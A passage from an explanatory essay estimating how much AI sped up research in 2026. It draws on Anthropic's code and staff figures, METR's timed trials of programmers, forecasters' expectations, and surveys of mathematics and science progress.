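If the 12 is right, it suggests how much scarce compute limits research. In the formula with a ceiling and equal weights, 12 times the labour speeds up software 2.6-fold when the exponent ρ is −0.4, as in US manufacturing, and 3-fold when it is −0.2. Both results fit METR's doubling. With ρ at −1, the speedup would be only 1.8-fold, too little to double overall progress. Taken at face value, Anthropic's experience fits a moderate bottleneck better than a severe one, but this conclusion rests on a Slack poll.

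### Code and automated tasks

One way to estimate the speedup without asking people for their opinions is to count how much code they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried.

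The simplest such model divides research into coding and other work, with output proportional to code^a × other work^(1−a), where a is coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^a, which is 2.8 if coding is half of the work and 2 if it is a third.

The extra code was probably useful even without a matching increase in other work, because otherwise the researchers would have had little reason to write so much of it. If coding and other work each took up half of the job and had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let people spend at most twice as long on everything else. They could then use only twice as much code, but Anthropic reported eight times as much.

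The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI systems may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people write code for less important purposes when it takes less effort. One reader of Kwa's note said his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Kwa says at the top of the note that other METR staff disagree with his conclusion.

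In a narrower measure, Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for some caution. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from AI helping people with the tasks they still lead, as METR also heard in its interviews.

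Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The report describes models that build and train their successors as still in the future.

OpenAI has had no comparable outside audit. The company has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, and it uses far more of its research compute to run coding models than it did at the start of 2026. Neither shows how much faster its models are improving.

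### What happened when developers were timed

The main reason to be suspicious of self-reports is an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's summary. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

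| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| The programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The tools slowed them down, but even afterwards they believed the tools had sped them up, overestimating their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for a bias of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 12x to 8x, though nobody knows whether people misjudge a large gain by as much as a small loss.

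The result applies to expert programmers working on large projects they already knew well, with tools that are now long out of date. METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took about 4 percent less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which it would have helped most.

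Other estimates from that period were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. These figures cover only engineering, and the effect on overall progress would have been smaller.

Six months later, METR found a doubling of overall progress. Better models explain some of the difference, but the trials also studied different people doing different work. The programmers in the trials maintained mature open-source software, whereas Anthropic's staff use unreleased models, can spend far more on running them, and have reorganized their work around them. No controlled experiment has yet confirmed a speedup close to what Anthropic's staff report. A trial with late-2026 models would be valuable, but METR or whoever ran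 it would have to persuade enough people to work without AI.

### What forecasters expected

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's central estimate is well above that range, even after removing the 20 percent of the acceleration that it attributes to other causes. But the low end of METR's estimate is 1.3x, and attributing 80 percent of that increase to AI gives the 1.24x calculated above, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast therefore looks too low, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

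Anthropic's own estimates also rose within a few weeks. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5x or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7x, and METR gave 1.9x. All three figures largely use the same index, with more models added each time, so they are not independent measurements.

Zvi considers a doubling in October 2026 to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers thought extreme when it appeared. He also found it strange that METR's researchers were surprised, given what the AI companies had already been saying. He has a point, but the companies' claims had mostly been about productivity, and self-reports of productivity have a poor record. METR's doubling is a measurement of the models themselves, and until the audit nobody outside Anthropic had the scores needed to make it.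 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, because it suggests that AI tools are already speeding up the development of new models and that nothing obvious will stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

### Mathematics and the natural sciences

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster outside AI companies too. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had changed the rate. Their study predates that autumn's results in mathematics, where the change is now easy to see.

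*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Mathematicians and AI systems together were resolving these problems at a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the previous record and nearly 70 times the average since 1992.

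No other field has numbers like these, partly for reasons specific to mathematics. Few research fields are less limited by experiments. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it in a formal language such as Lean, so AI systems can try many approaches without waiting for anyone.

The count still overstates how much mathematics as a whole has sped up. AI companies have good reason to aim their best models at famous problems, while most mathematicians work on less famous ones and also spend time developing theories and finding new questions. The rate also can't last. At 64 a year, the other 68 problems on the list would run out in about 13 months, unless they are much harder. However, the successes are not limited to easy types of result such as counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the past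 decade.

Most scientists report much smaller gains. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half of them used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. Someone who used to work 45 hours a week and now does the same work in 38 has sped up by about 1.2x. This estimate relies on self-reports, which have the problems METR found, and it measures time saved rather than discoveries.

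In the same survey, about 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This is what the sceptics predicted for laboratory science. A longer list of hypotheses still helps, because a scientist who can run only ten experiments a year does better testing the best ten ideas out of a hundred than the best ten out of twenty. But the scientist can't run more experiments until somebody builds more instruments, hires more technicians or automates the laboratory.
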